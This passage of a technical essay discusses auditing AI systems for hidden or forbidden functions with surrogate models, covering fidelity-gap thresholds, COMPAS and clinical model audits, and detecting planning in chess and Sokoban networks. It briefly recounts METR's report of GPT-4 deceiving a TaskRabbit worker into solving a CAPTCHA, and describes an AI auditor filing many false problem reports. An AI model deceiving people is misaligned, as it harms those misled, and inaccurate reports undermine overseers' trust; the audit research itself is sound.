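The limit may fail for combinations that include the absence of an output. Suppose the system sends a customer a baby advertisement with probability 0.5 and, independently, a wine advertisement with probability 0.2. The probability that the customer gets the baby advertisement without the wine one is 0.4. A surrogate with independent probabilities of 0.5 for the baby advertisement and 0.6 for the wine one understates neither, but its probability for the same combination is only 0.2.

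Ceragioli and Primiero studied only whether copies preserve outputs, and they warn that properties such as fairness may need special precautions. For example, a system may be fair with respect to each of two attributes but unfair to people who have both. Finding that a copy lacks a forbidden function does not show that the original lacks it, because even an exact copy need only match the original's outputs.

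### Setting a threshold

The auditor needs to decide how large a fidelity gap must be to count as evidence. The procedure described here comes from ordinary diagnostic testing. No one has yet tried it on a surrogate test in an experiment, and the figures for the controls are invented.

To estimate how much of the gap could be due to chance, the auditor trains both surrogates ten times from different random starting weights and averages the ten gaps. If both surrogates varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.35 points, as the student models of Stanton and colleagues did, a single gap would have a standard deviation of $0.35\sqrt{2}$, or about 0.5 points, and the average of ten gaps would have one of about 0.16 points. Random differences in training would then seldom produce an average gap above 0.3 points. However, all ten runs use the same test records, so the auditor should also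 check the gap on a fresh sample of customers.

This rules out chance but not an innocent cause, such as a rule that only the surrogate with pregnancy status learns. To measure how often innocent systems produce gaps, the auditor needs *negative controls*, systems known to lack the function, as well as positive ones. The auditor might build 20 advertising systems that infer pregnancy and 20 that don't, and run the whole test on each. Some of the negative controls should use age or the presence of small children, because very simple systems alone would make false alarms look rarer than they are.

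| Threshold for the gap | Positive controls above it | Negative controls above it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 18 of 20 (90%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |
| 1.5 points | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 of 20 (5%) |

The higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more systems that have the function. The auditor should choose between the two thresholds before testing the retailer's system. Twenty controls give only rough estimates of the error rates. Even if none of the 20 negative controls exceeded a threshold, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as 14%, since at that rate there is still a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in 20 controls.

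### How likely the function is after a positive result

A test that detects 90% of systems with the function may still be wrong about most of the systems it flags. Suppose 10% of retailers' systems infer pregnancy and the auditor uses the lower threshold. Among 1,000 systems, 100 contain the function, and 90 of these show a gap above the threshold. Of the other 900, 180 (20%) also show such a gap and are false alarms. Only 90 of the 270 flagged systems, or 33%, contain the function.

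In symbols, let $H$ mean that the function is present and $E$ that the gap exceeds the threshold. Bayes' theorem gives

$$\Pr(H|E) = \frac{\Pr(E|H)\Pr(H)}{\Pr(E|H)\Pr(H) + \Pr(E|\neg H)\Pr(\neg H)} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The probability that the function is present, given a test result, depends heavily on the *base rate*, the share of systems that contain the function. If a former employee's testimony had already put that probability at 50%, the same gap would raise it to 82%. With the higher threshold and a base rate of 10%, a positive result means a 57% chance that the function is present.

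A small gap lowers the probability that the function is present. At the lower threshold, 730 of the 1,000 systems show no gap large enough to count, and only 10 of those 730 contain the function, so its probability falls from 10% to 1.4%. This figure applies only if real forbidden functions are about as easy to detect as those in the positive controls. The test would usually miss a function that affects one record in 10,000, so a small gap is no reason to think such a function is absent.

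Repeating the test adds less evidence than its error rates suggest, because an innocent rule that produced the first gap will probably produce the second as well. If the second test had the same error rates and its errors were independent, two positive results would raise the probability from 10% to 69%. A different kind of check, such as deleting lotion purchases and resubmitting the records, is less likely to repeat the error.

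Nobody knows what share of retailers' systems infer pregnancy, so it seems best to report the ratio of the two rates as well. Here, a system with the function is 4.5 times as likely to show a gap as one without it. Readers can combine this ratio with their own estimate of the share of systems that infer pregnancy.

### The dispute over inferring abilities from behaviour

Researchers in AI safety disagree about how much they can infer about a system's abilities from its behaviour. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) describes tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates language models for dangerous abilities such as deception and planning. METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the errand site TaskRabbit into solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected that people had guided GPT-4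 heavily, and that it was unclear whether the model could form the beliefs that lying requires.

Other critics worry more generally that people attribute minds to almost anything that talks. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, credited it with understanding. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus gives an example from the video game Breakout. Observers thought a program had realised that it should dig a tunnel through a wall, but slight changes to such games often reveal that the program has learned only a superficial routine.

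Rushing finds that these criticisms share a rule, which he calls the *overattribution heuristic*. Under this rule, behaviour is evidence of a cognitive ability only if there is a theoretical reason to expect the ability. The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller hold that understanding language requires *symbol grounding*, a connection between words and the things they refer to.

To make the rule precise, let $H$ now mean that a system has the ability, $E$ that it passes a behavioural test, and $A$ that it has the theoretical feature. Rushing states the heuristic as four conditions:

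- $\Pr(H|E) = \Pr(H)$: passing the test is no evidence by itself.
- $\Pr(H|E,A) > \Pr(H|A)$: if the feature is present, passing is evidence for the ability.
- $\Pr(H|\neg E,\neg A) < \Pr(H|\neg A)$: if the feature is absent, failing is evidence against the ability.
- $\Pr(H|E,A) > \Pr(H|E)$: among systems that pass, the feature makes the ability more likely.

He proves that these conditions imply $\Pr(A|\neg E) > \Pr(A|E)$, so systems that fail the test are more likely to have the feature than systems that pass.

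Suppose, for example, that among systems with grounding, 80% of those that pass and 60% of those that fail understand language. Among systems without grounding, the figures are 20% and 0%. Passing makes understanding more likely in both groups, so it can be uninformative overall only if grounding is rarer among the systems that pass. If a third of those that pass and two thirds of those that fail have grounding, 40% of the systems understand language whether they pass or fail.

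Rushing considers this absurd, because a trash can's failure to answer questions would make it more likely to have symbol grounding. This reasoning also conflicts with the critics' view that grounding helps produce competent behaviour.

A weaker heuristic would allow passing to count as very slight evidence, raising the probability of the ability by a small amount $\epsilon$. Rushing shows that

$$\Pr(H|E) - \Pr(H|\neg E) = \frac{\epsilon}{\Pr(\neg E)}.$$

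If this difference is close to zero, he argues, the absurd result returns in most cases. If it isn't, failing must be very rare, which would make sophisticated behaviour common in the world. But a critic can accept that such behaviour is common within a narrower group. Most current language models may well pass a given written test, even though most objects would fail it. If only 2% of models fail and $\epsilon$ is one percentage point, the difference is 50 points, so failing reveals much more than passing does.

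The critics' strongest reply may be to reject the first and third conditions. Bender and Koller hold that a system trained only on text lacks grounding and therefore cannot understand language. If they are right, the probability that such a system understands is zero whether it passes or fails. Behaviour then provides no evidence about these systems, though it may about others, and Rushing's absurd conclusion doesn't follow. The only change Rushing considers to the third condition is reversing it, so that failing would make the ability more likely, but the critics can say instead that failing makes no difference.

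The reply works only if we are certain that grounding is necessary and that the system lacks it. A critic who allows even a 10% chance of error on these points has to give behaviour some weight. Rushing recommends weighing several theories of how the behaviour might arise and losing confidence in those that did not predict it. This seems right for understanding, where the theories are in dispute, but it gives no figure for how much a passed test should count.

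An auditor of the retailer can estimate that figure by building control systems with and without the forbidden function and counting how often each kind produces a gap. Tests for understanding still lack a positive control, because nobody can yet build a language model that all sides would agree understands.

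## Two audits of risk-scoring models

Two published audits of risk scores tested steps needed to compare a surrogate that has a forbidden function with one that lacks it, but neither made the full comparison. Tan and colleagues used their method, Distill-and-Compare, to train readable copies of four scores, some of them secret. Liu and Yang planted known flaws in clinical models and checked whether a language model could find them through queries alone.

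### Copying a score and predicting the outcome

Tan and colleagues had in mind an auditor who cannot submit queries and has only a table of past cases, with some facts about each person, the person's risk score, and what happened later. The news organisation ProPublica obtained such a table through a public records request to Broward County, Florida. The county used COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend.

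The auditor trains two models on the table. The *mimic model* is a surrogate that learns to reproduce the risk scores, and the *outcome model* learns to predict what happened. Both have the same design and use the same facts about the same people. If the mimic model gives a group a higher risk than the outcome model does, the scores probably overstate that group's risk.

A person has to be able to read both models and subtract one from the other. Tan and colleagues therefore used additive models, which add up a separate contribution from each input and, optionally, from pairs of inputs:

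$$M(x) = a + \sum_i c_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}(x_i, x_j).$$

If $x_i$ is age, $c_i$ is a curve that shows how much each age adds to or subtracts from the risk. $M(x)$ is the predicted score in the mimic and the *log-odds* of the outcome in the outcome model. The log-odds of an event with probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$.

The subtraction makes sense only if both models use the same scale. Actual risk hardly rose with the Chicago police score below about 350 out of 500, but climbed steeply above that. Tan and colleagues first converted these scores so that they rose linearly with the log-odds of the outcome. They did the same for the ratings of Lending Club, an online lender, but COMPAS scores already had this property.

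### Results for four scores

Tan and colleagues began with two scores whose contents they could check. One was a published formula for the chance that a person stopped by New York police has a weapon. It gives three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. They applied the formula to 126,457 stops from 2012 and trained a mimic with 40 inputs on the resulting scores. The mimic recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave the other inputs a weight of zero.

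The other was the Strategic Subject List, the Chicago police score that Yeom and colleagues copied with a linear formula. The City of Chicago's *Strategic Subject List* page lists eight inputs, including age at the latest arrest and the number of times a person had been the victim of a shooting. Tan and colleagues gave the mimic these eight and eight others, including race and sex. The mimic used only the eight official inputs. The outcome model also used some of the others, so those inputs held information about future shootings that the score left out.

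This check is reliable only if the official list of inputs is correct. According to View from the Ground's *Chicago's Criminal Justice Playbook*, which cites the newspaper South Side Weekly, a second step adjusted people's scores using the records of those arrested with them. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) contradicts this. It gives the same eight inputs for the last version of the List and states that police training material mentioning shared arrests was out of date.

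Tan and colleagues did not know which inputs COMPAS used. Their mimic of COMPAS and their outcome model agreed on the effects of prior offences and of age between 20 and 70. At ages 18 and 19, the mimic gave a low risk, while the outcome model put the risk of young people highest. Compared with the outcomes, the mimic also rated risk too high for African Americans and women, and too low for white defendants and men.

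These differences may arise because only 3% of the people in the data were between 18 and 20, so the models had few examples to learn from. COMPAS may also be too simple to combine inputs. When Tan and colleagues allowed pairs of inputs to interact, very young age interacted strongly with gender, the seriousness of the charge and the length of stay. A score that cannot represent such combinations might instead lower the predicted risk for all very young defendants.

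The recorded outcomes are also imperfect. Tan and colleagues warn that the outcomes may reflect past discrimination against African Americans. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, which raised the reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. An outcome model trained on that data would overstate risk overall. Its comparison between groups would be reliable only if the extra reoffenders were spread fairly evenly among them.

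Tan and colleagues studied Lending Club loans issued from 2007 to 2011. A home mortgage raised the risk of default more in 2007 and 2008, around the time of the American housing crisis, than in later years. This effect was much smaller in the mimic than in the outcome model, perhaps because the lender was slow to update its ratings.

They also compared additive copies with linear ones and with random forests, which average many decision trees and can represent more complicated rules. The table gives each copy's root mean square error, a measure of its typical error in points of the score.

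| Score and scale | Linear | Additive | Additive with pairs | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, 1–10 | 2.11 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| Lending Club, 2–36 | 3.27 | 2.60 | 2.52 | 2.48 |
| Chicago police, 0–500 | 17.4 | 17.2 | 16.5 | 14.0 |
| New York stops, 0–5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

More flexible copies did better on Lending Club and Chicago, so these scores probably use their inputs in ways that a linear formula cannot reproduce. For COMPAS, every copy, however flexible, was off by about two points on a ten-point scale. Adding 3,000 people reduced the error only from 2.0 to 1.98, and training on 1,000 people raised it only to 2.1. The COMPAS copies therefore seem to have lacked information rather than flexibility or examples.

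### The test for missing features

Tan and colleagues designed a statistical test for this kind of gap in the data. If a score uses a fact that the table omits, and that fact also helps to predict the outcome, both models should do badly on the same people. The test has three steps:

1. Train the mimic and the outcome model on the same table.
2. For each person, calculate the size of the mimic's error, $|\hat S - S|$, and of the outcome model's error, $|\hat O - O|$.
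3. Calculate the correlation between the two sizes, with a confidence interval. If the whole interval is clearly above zero, the table probably lacks an important feature.

As an invented example, suppose that COMPAS uses unemployment, which the table doesn't record. Among defendants with the same age and criminal record, the 20% who are unemployed score 8 and reoffend 60% of the time. The other 80% score 3 and reoffend 20% of the time. The mimic gives all these defendants the average score of 4, so it is off by 4 points for the unemployed and by 1 for the others. The outcome model gives them all a risk of 28%, so it is off by an average of 0.54 for the unemployed and 0.37 for the others. The correlation between the sizes of the two models' errors is 0.36.

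For COMPAS, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation was 0.10 to 0.13, and two other measures of correlation were also clearly above zero. Tan and colleagues concluded that the ProPublica data probably lack one or more key features that COMPAS uses. They could not distinguish the correlation from zero for Lending Club or the New York stops. For Chicago, no measure exceeded 0.03. This slightly supports the official list of inputs, since records of people's associates would presumably help to predict shootings.

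Later work supports the result for COMPAS. Rudin and colleagues counted how many of the questionnaire items behind the general COMPAS score they could compute from ProPublica's data and court records. They could compute all four items on criminal involvement, but none of the 12 on work and education and none of the 10 on substance abuse. In a reply to equivant, the company that owns COMPAS, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) wrote in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that it might be impossible to reconstruct the general score further without data on these two subjects. In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant says that the risk assessment has only six inputs, but one input may combine the answers to many questions.

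The test is not designed to detect a feature that affects the score but doesn't help to predict the outcome. It can also miss a feature because it ignores the direction of errors. If half of the defendants in the example were unemployed, the mimic would be off by 2.5 points for everyone, and the sizes of the errors would show no correlation. Comparing errors with their plus and minus signs would solve this problem.

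A correlation can also appear when no feature is missing. The mimic and the outcome model share a design, so if the score depends on a computation that this design cannot perform, both may fail on the same people. An auditor looking for a forbidden function could therefore repeat the test with more flexible models. If the correlation disappears, the first design probably could not perform a computation that the score depends on. If it remains, the table probably lacks information. This use of the test is only a proposal.

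Missing features also make the mimic's curves unreliable. Rudin and colleagues objected that if age is correlated with unrecorded answers, the mimic will use age to make up for them, and its age curve will no longer show how COMPAS uses age. The same applies to race. Rudin and colleagues instead estimated age's contribution from the lowest scores at each age, subtracted it, and trained models to predict the rest of the score with and without race as an input.

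Including race made little difference to how well the models predicted the rest of the score. The error of a random forest was 0.533 without race and 0.524 with it, and three other kinds of model gave similar results. Rudin and colleagues concluded that COMPAS depends on race at most weakly after accounting for age and criminal history. Their comparison resembles a surrogate test with race in place of the function's result. But none of the models predicted the rest of the score well, so the small gap is weak evidence that COMPAS does not depend on race.

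### Planting flaws in clinical models

Liu and Yang built their own target systems, so they knew where the flaws were. They trained four kinds of model on 11,749 patients from the International Stroke Trial. One version of each kind predicted death within six months and another predicted death or dependency, which gave eight clean models. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each by adding a function $\delta$ to the model's log-odds:

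$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x).$$

Each copy had one of three kinds of flaw:

- *An under-predicted subgroup.* The function subtracted 1.0 for patients who met two or three conditions, such as women who had lost half of their field of vision. This turns a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. The subgroups contained 6% to 13% of patients.
- *A reversed risk factor.* The function subtracted twice the factor's effect. If drowsiness had raised the log-odds by 0.8, it now lowered them by 0.8.
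- *An implausible step.* The function added or subtracted 1.0 for everyone above an arbitrary cut-off, such as a systolic blood pressure of 159.

GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times without knowing which ones were flawed. Liu and Yang gave the models random labels, and fixed the list of flaws and the judging rules before the first run. The instructions didn't mention planted flaws, and Astra's only tool ran calculations and returned the model's predictions. Before the runs, Liu and Yang found that the tool's error messages could expose the added function, so they removed this information. They later checked Astra's 1,219 tool calls for attempts to look inside the tool or the model and found none.

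The instructions did name the three kinds of problem that Astra should report. As Liu and Yang acknowledge, the audit therefore does not show what Astra would find if nobody told it which kinds to look for.

### Copies, planted flaws and false reports

Liu and Yang fitted simple formulas to the models, as a human analyst might. On later patients, Astra's surrogate formulas matched the models more closely than these did, with a mean $R^2$ of 0.976 against 0.959. The simpler formulas had 42 terms, about a third as many as a typical Astra formula. In the table, an explainable boosting machine is an additive model with up to ten pairs of inputs, and gradient-boosted trees are decision trees added one after another during training to correct earlier errors.

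| Kind of model | Astra's $R^2$ | Analyst's $R^2$ | Runs that found the planted flaw | Problems reported per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 15 of 18 | 1.5 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 18 of 18 | 22.5 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 18 of 18 | 19.0 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 18 of 18 | 4.1 |
| All | 0.976 | 0.959 | 69 of 72 | 11.8 |

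Astra missed only one flaw, in a logistic regression, the kind of model it copied best. It found every flaw in the neural networks, which it copied worst, so high fidelity does not guarantee that an auditor will notice a flaw. The missed flaw was the smallest planted reversal. The factor's average effect in the clean model was 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the other reversed factors.

All three runs on each model agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models rather than 72 independent trials. The 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws found is 80% to 99%.

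Liu and Yang wrote a program for this audit that found all 24 flaws, and none of its 45 reports failed their check. They wrote it knowing the three kinds of flaw and gave it a list of risk factors whose direction of effect doctors already know. Its reports also used the same measures as the check, so they were almost certain to pass. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026) reports a similar result for small networks, where a direct test against the protocol they were meant to follow separated every flawed network from the healthy ones in less than a second. When auditors can state exactly what counts as a violation, they may not need a language model.

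Astra's lists of problems were much less reliable than its record on planted flaws suggests. It reported 1,132 problems, and a program could check 1,089 of them. To pass, a report generally had to match an average effect of at least 0.25 in log-odds. Of the reports checked, 60% failed, although Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail.

They examined the failures after seeing the results. Of the 655 failed reports, 412 described something the model did on average, but with an effect below 0.25. Nearly all of these were small steps. Another 79 were true of at least 5% of patients. The other 164, or 15% of all checkable reports, described behaviour that was not found in the model at all. This share was 9% for reports of steps, but 55% for claims that a risk factor worked in the wrong direction.

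These reports make it hard to clear a clean model, because Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on clean models. Counting only the first problem on each list, and only if it passes the check, would be more useful. The first problem was the planted flaw in 68 of the 72 runs on flawed models, and it passed the check in 6 of the 24 runs on clean ones. By this rule, Astra would detect at least 94% of the flaws with a false-alarm rate of 25%, so a positive result would be at least 3.8 times as likely for a flawed model as for a clean one. The rule comes from the same data as these rates, so it would need to be tested on new data.

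Liu and Yang ran a small comparison of audits with and without access to the weights, and the copies were nearly equal in fidelity. Both neural networks they used were clean, so the result does not show whether access to the weights helps to find flaws.

An earlier study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), did compare finding a flaw with the weights and with predictions alone. Liu and Yang trained a small network on records of simulated patients with bleeding around the brain, and the records understated deaths among women farmers over 65. Astra found this group in all three runs with the weights and in all three with predictions alone. Here the network had learned the flaw from its training data, so the flaw was in its weights rather than in a function added to its output.

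### What the audits can show about a forbidden function

The central comparison in Distill-and-Compare could miss a retailer that infers pregnancy. Suppose an auditor trains a mimic on the retailer's scores for baby advertisements and an outcome model on records of which customers buy baby products. If the retailer infers pregnancy accurately and uses it to predict purchases, the scores will fit the purchases and the two models may look almost the same. A difference between the models suggests that the scores are wrong about some customers, but the comparison can miss a forbidden function that makes the scores more accurate.

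The mimic is more useful for this purpose than the difference. The auditor could train a second mimic with pregnancy status as an extra input and compare how closely the two reproduce the score. The checks on the New York and Chicago scores suggest that a mimic can reveal which recorded inputs a score uses, but not that it can reveal a quantity the score computes from those inputs. Tan and colleagues had no record of what the COMPAS and Lending Club scores contained, so they couldn't check their interpretations of those scores against one.

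Liu and Yang planted the flaws themselves, so they could count the ones Astra missed. But every planted flaw changed the outputs in a way that a careful doctor would consider a mistake, and Astra's instructions were to look for such mistakes. An accurate inference of pregnancy might produce sensible advertisements and never appear on a list of problems. The 96% success rate is therefore weak evidence that Astra would detect a forbidden function that works well.

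They also judged Astra's reports separately from its surrogates, so they never used a difference in fidelity to decide whether a model was flawed. They have published all 32 models, which could serve as controls for such a test. Each planted subgroup depends on a combination of conditions, such as being female *and* having lost half of the field of vision. An additive formula cannot represent such a combination, but one that also multiplies pairs of inputs can represent most of the subgroups at least roughly. If the surrogate test works, the gap in fidelity between the two formulas should be larger for the eight copies with a planted subgroup than for the clean models they came from.

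## Testing game-playing networks for planning

Planning usually makes a system better at its task, unlike the flaws that Liu and Yang planted. Suppose a rule allows a system to react to the current situation but not to work out future moves. Games are suitable for testing whether a system follows this rule because some game programs certainly search through future moves, and researchers can look inside networks that might do so.

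### Two explanations for a good move

Suppose a chess network moves its knight to a square where a pawn must capture it, then checkmates with a rook. The network may have computed the capture and the checkmate before it moved the knight. Or it may have learned from millions of games that such a sacrifice tends to work when the pieces form a certain pattern. The moves are the same in both cases, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

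*An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) defines planning by behaviour. A planning agent should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and perform better when it has more time to think. The paper also asks whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that has learned to imitate a planner almost perfectly, but it adopts the behavioural definition without settling this.

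Under this definition, good enough play in new situations counts as planning. A surrogate that closely copies a planner therefore also plans, so no surrogate can reproduce the behaviour without the function. A surrogate test needs a structural definition of planning instead.

### Copying a chess engine without explicit search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) studied how well a network could play chess without searching through sequences of future moves. They trained what amount to surrogates of Stockfish 16, a chess engine that does search this way.

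"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes networks trained on positions from 10 million games on the website Lichess. The chess engine Stockfish spent 50 milliseconds estimating the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15.3 billion estimates for about 530 million positions. The largest network was a transformer with 270 million parameters and 16 layers. It receives a position and one legal move, and predicts Stockfish's estimate. To play, it rates every legal move and picks the one it rates highest, without trying out any sequence of moves.

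Memorisation can't explain the network's good play, because nearly every game reaches positions that aren't in the training data. Only 1.33% of the test puzzles' starting positions were in that data.

| Player | Explicit search | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | No | 2025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million | No | 2259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
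| Leela Chess Zero, policy network only | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| Leela Chess Zero with search | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |
| Stockfish, 50 ms per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |

The largest transformer is rated 412 points below Stockfish, so by the usual rating formula its expected score in a match against Stockfish is about 9%. Its Lichess rating was 2895 against humans, which is grandmaster level, but 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggest three possible reasons for the gap: humans resign lost games while programs play on, the two groups' ratings may not be comparable, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.

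Stockfish searches and the surrogate does not, but this difference may not explain the whole 412-point gap that an auditor might take as a sign of a missing function. In games, Stockfish also had the earlier moves, which matter for rules such as the draw when a position occurs three times, while the transformer received little beyond the current position. Training may also have failed to find the best possible copy, as it did for the student networks that Stanton and colleagues trained to sort photographs.

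Playing strength is also different from fidelity to Stockfish. A version with 9 million parameters solved 83% of a smaller set of puzzles but chose Stockfish's preferred move in only 63% of ordinary positions. Some of these disagreements are harmless because several moves may be equally good.

The ratings also reflect some help from Stockfish. When the transformer gave each of its five best moves a more than 99% chance of winning, it could not tell a quick win from a slow one and sometimes failed to finish the game. In these positions, Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to confirm that all five moves were winning, then played the one Stockfish ranked highest. This is a sensible fix for a chess program, but an auditor's surrogate must not take moves from the system it is copying.

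Ruoss and colleagues also varied the number of layers while keeping the number of parameters the same.

| Layers | Puzzles solved | Stockfish's best move chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 40.5% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 79.5% | 60.7% |
| 16 | 81.3% | 61.6% |
| 32 | 79.5% | 61.2% |

A transformer may learn to spread a repeated computation, such as a search, across its layers. The higher scores from eight layers upward fit this idea. But the four-layer network did worse than the two-layer one, which depth alone cannot explain. An auditor should therefore be careful about blaming a shallow surrogate's failure on a lack of planning.

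### Look-ahead inside a one-pass network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of the policy network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero. The full engine combines this network with a search program, but the paper studies the network alone. The network takes a position, processes it in a single pass through 15 layers, and gives each legal move a probability.

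Leela's developers had trained this network on the results of an earlier model's searches, but the network's own design includes no search routine. It therefore resembles a surrogate without explicit search.

Jenner and colleagues did not expect the network to look ahead in every position, so they selected puzzles that rules of thumb would probably fail to solve. They kept 22,500 of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, or 2.5%. Each one had to meet three conditions:

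- A much weaker network gave every move the winning player needed a probability of at most 10%.
- Leela's network gave each of those moves at least 50%.
- The weaker network gave the opponent's first reply at least 50%, so the reply was fairly obvious.

The last condition matters because an experimenter can search the network for a future move only if it is clear which move to look for. Below, the "first move" is the winning player's, the "second" is the opponent's reply, and the "third" is the winning player's next move.

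The main experiment used *activation patching*, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. Jenner and colleagues ran Leela's network on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version, perhaps with a pawn removed, in which the winning move no longer worked. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. During the run on the original puzzle, the researchers replaced one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered puzzle, then let the run continue. If the network then gave the winning move a much lower probability, the replaced activations had held information that it needed.

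In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log-odds of the correct *first* move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most influential square in each puzzle, excluding the landing squares of the first and third moves and the altered square, reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average, which would lower 50% to 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found an attention head that often carries information from the third move's landing square back to the first move's. Setting this connection to zero changes only one of about 1.5 million numbers, but it reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads connect squares that are a knight, bishop or rook move apart. In puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers stopped the heads matching the piece used in the third move from carrying information away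 from that move's landing square. This reduced the log-odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple model that reads a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probe identified the third move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights.

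Together, these experiments are strong evidence that the network uses future moves in the selected puzzles, but those puzzles were unusual. In 83% of them, compared with only 47% of the original set, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. The effects were generally much weaker in puzzles where the two moves landed on different squares. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play, so they did not test whether the network compares several lines.

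*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the work to alternative lines of play. It reports that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several sequences of moves, but that its look-ahead varies greatly with the position.

Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated the analysis on "forgotten" puzzles to find out whether look-ahead fails there or works but is overridden. According to its subtitle, learned priors (preferences acquired in training) override look-ahead. A surrogate test could miss look-ahead in such positions because the system's moves do not follow its result.

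### When the surrogate already contains the function

Jenner and colleagues point out that the transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, which is similar to Leela's network in design and strength, may also have learned to look ahead, though they did not examine it. If it did, it was a poor choice for a surrogate meant to lack the function. Ruoss and colleagues removed the search routine, but the network may have learned to do part of the search internally by training on search results.

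If such a network closely copied the behaviour, that would not show that the behaviour can arise without look-ahead. Its 412-point shortfall would measure the difference between Stockfish's search and a shorter, less reliable look-ahead, rather than the difference between planning and no planning. This is a real example of the regress in certifying surrogates.

One solution is to use weaker surrogates. The small network that Jenner and colleagues used to select puzzles has only 390,000 parameters and probably relies more on simple patterns. An auditor could train small and large surrogates on the same engine and compare their fidelity on puzzles that require different amounts of look-ahead. The test set could follow *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which groups puzzles by the number of moves to checkmate, from one to five, with 20,000 positions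 in each of the first four groups and 5,000 in the last. If the small surrogate fell further behind the large one with each extra move, a lack of look-ahead would be a plausible reason, but not the only one, because longer checkmates may also have patterns that are harder to recognise.

The test set should also include unfamiliar positions. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) trained a transformer with Stockfish 17 as its teacher and tested it on positions unlike those in its training data. An auditor could test a pair of surrogates in the same way.

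Another problem arises if the auditor gives the surrogate *with* the function the best move found by a separate search. That surrogate would then copy any strong player better, including one that plays well by rules of thumb, so the fidelity gap would flag all of them. Mistakes are more informative. A program that searches four moves ahead misses a threat on the fifth, so a surrogate given the result of a four-move search should make the same error. A player that relies on patterns would probably make different errors. An auditor could therefore measure the gap in positions where a short search chooses the wrong move, although this proposal is untested.

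### More time to think in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a grid of walls and floor squares. The player cannot pull a box, so a box pushed into the wrong corner is stuck there and makes the level unsolvable. A greedy player who fills the nearest target first may block the way to the others.

Guez and colleagues trained a network called DRC on levels with four boxes, using only rewards. They gave it no rules of the game and no search routine. DRC is *recurrent*, meaning it keeps a memory from one step to the next. The main version has three layers and runs them three times before each move. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels, compared with 96% for the best network without a memory. With seven boxes, its success rate fell by only 3.5%.

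Their test of thinking time needs no access to the network's activations. They held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept running. This improved performance by about 5% on medium-difficulty levels, but a simpler recurrent network did not benefit.

The network may improve because it extends a plan during the extra steps, but it may also need those steps to carry information across the board. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained their own DRC and found further evidence for planning. Six extra steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, and levels with longer solutions tended to need more extra steps. On levels that this DRC solved only with the extra steps, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have them.

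DRC also sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues call this *pacing* and argue that it gives the network time to plan. Forcing DRC to take six thinking steps removed about 75% of the circles that otherwise occurred in the first five steps of a level. When the researchers replaced individual circles with the same number of thinking steps, DRC then followed the same path for 30 or more steps in at least 60% of levels.

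DRC may pace, walking in a circle the first time a board position occurs and pushing a box the second time, so the same visible input leads to two different moves. A surrogate without memory would fail to copy this whether or not it could plan. Both surrogates should therefore receive the earlier moves, or at least a count of the steps so far.

### Reading and changing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether a DRC network plans. They counted an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

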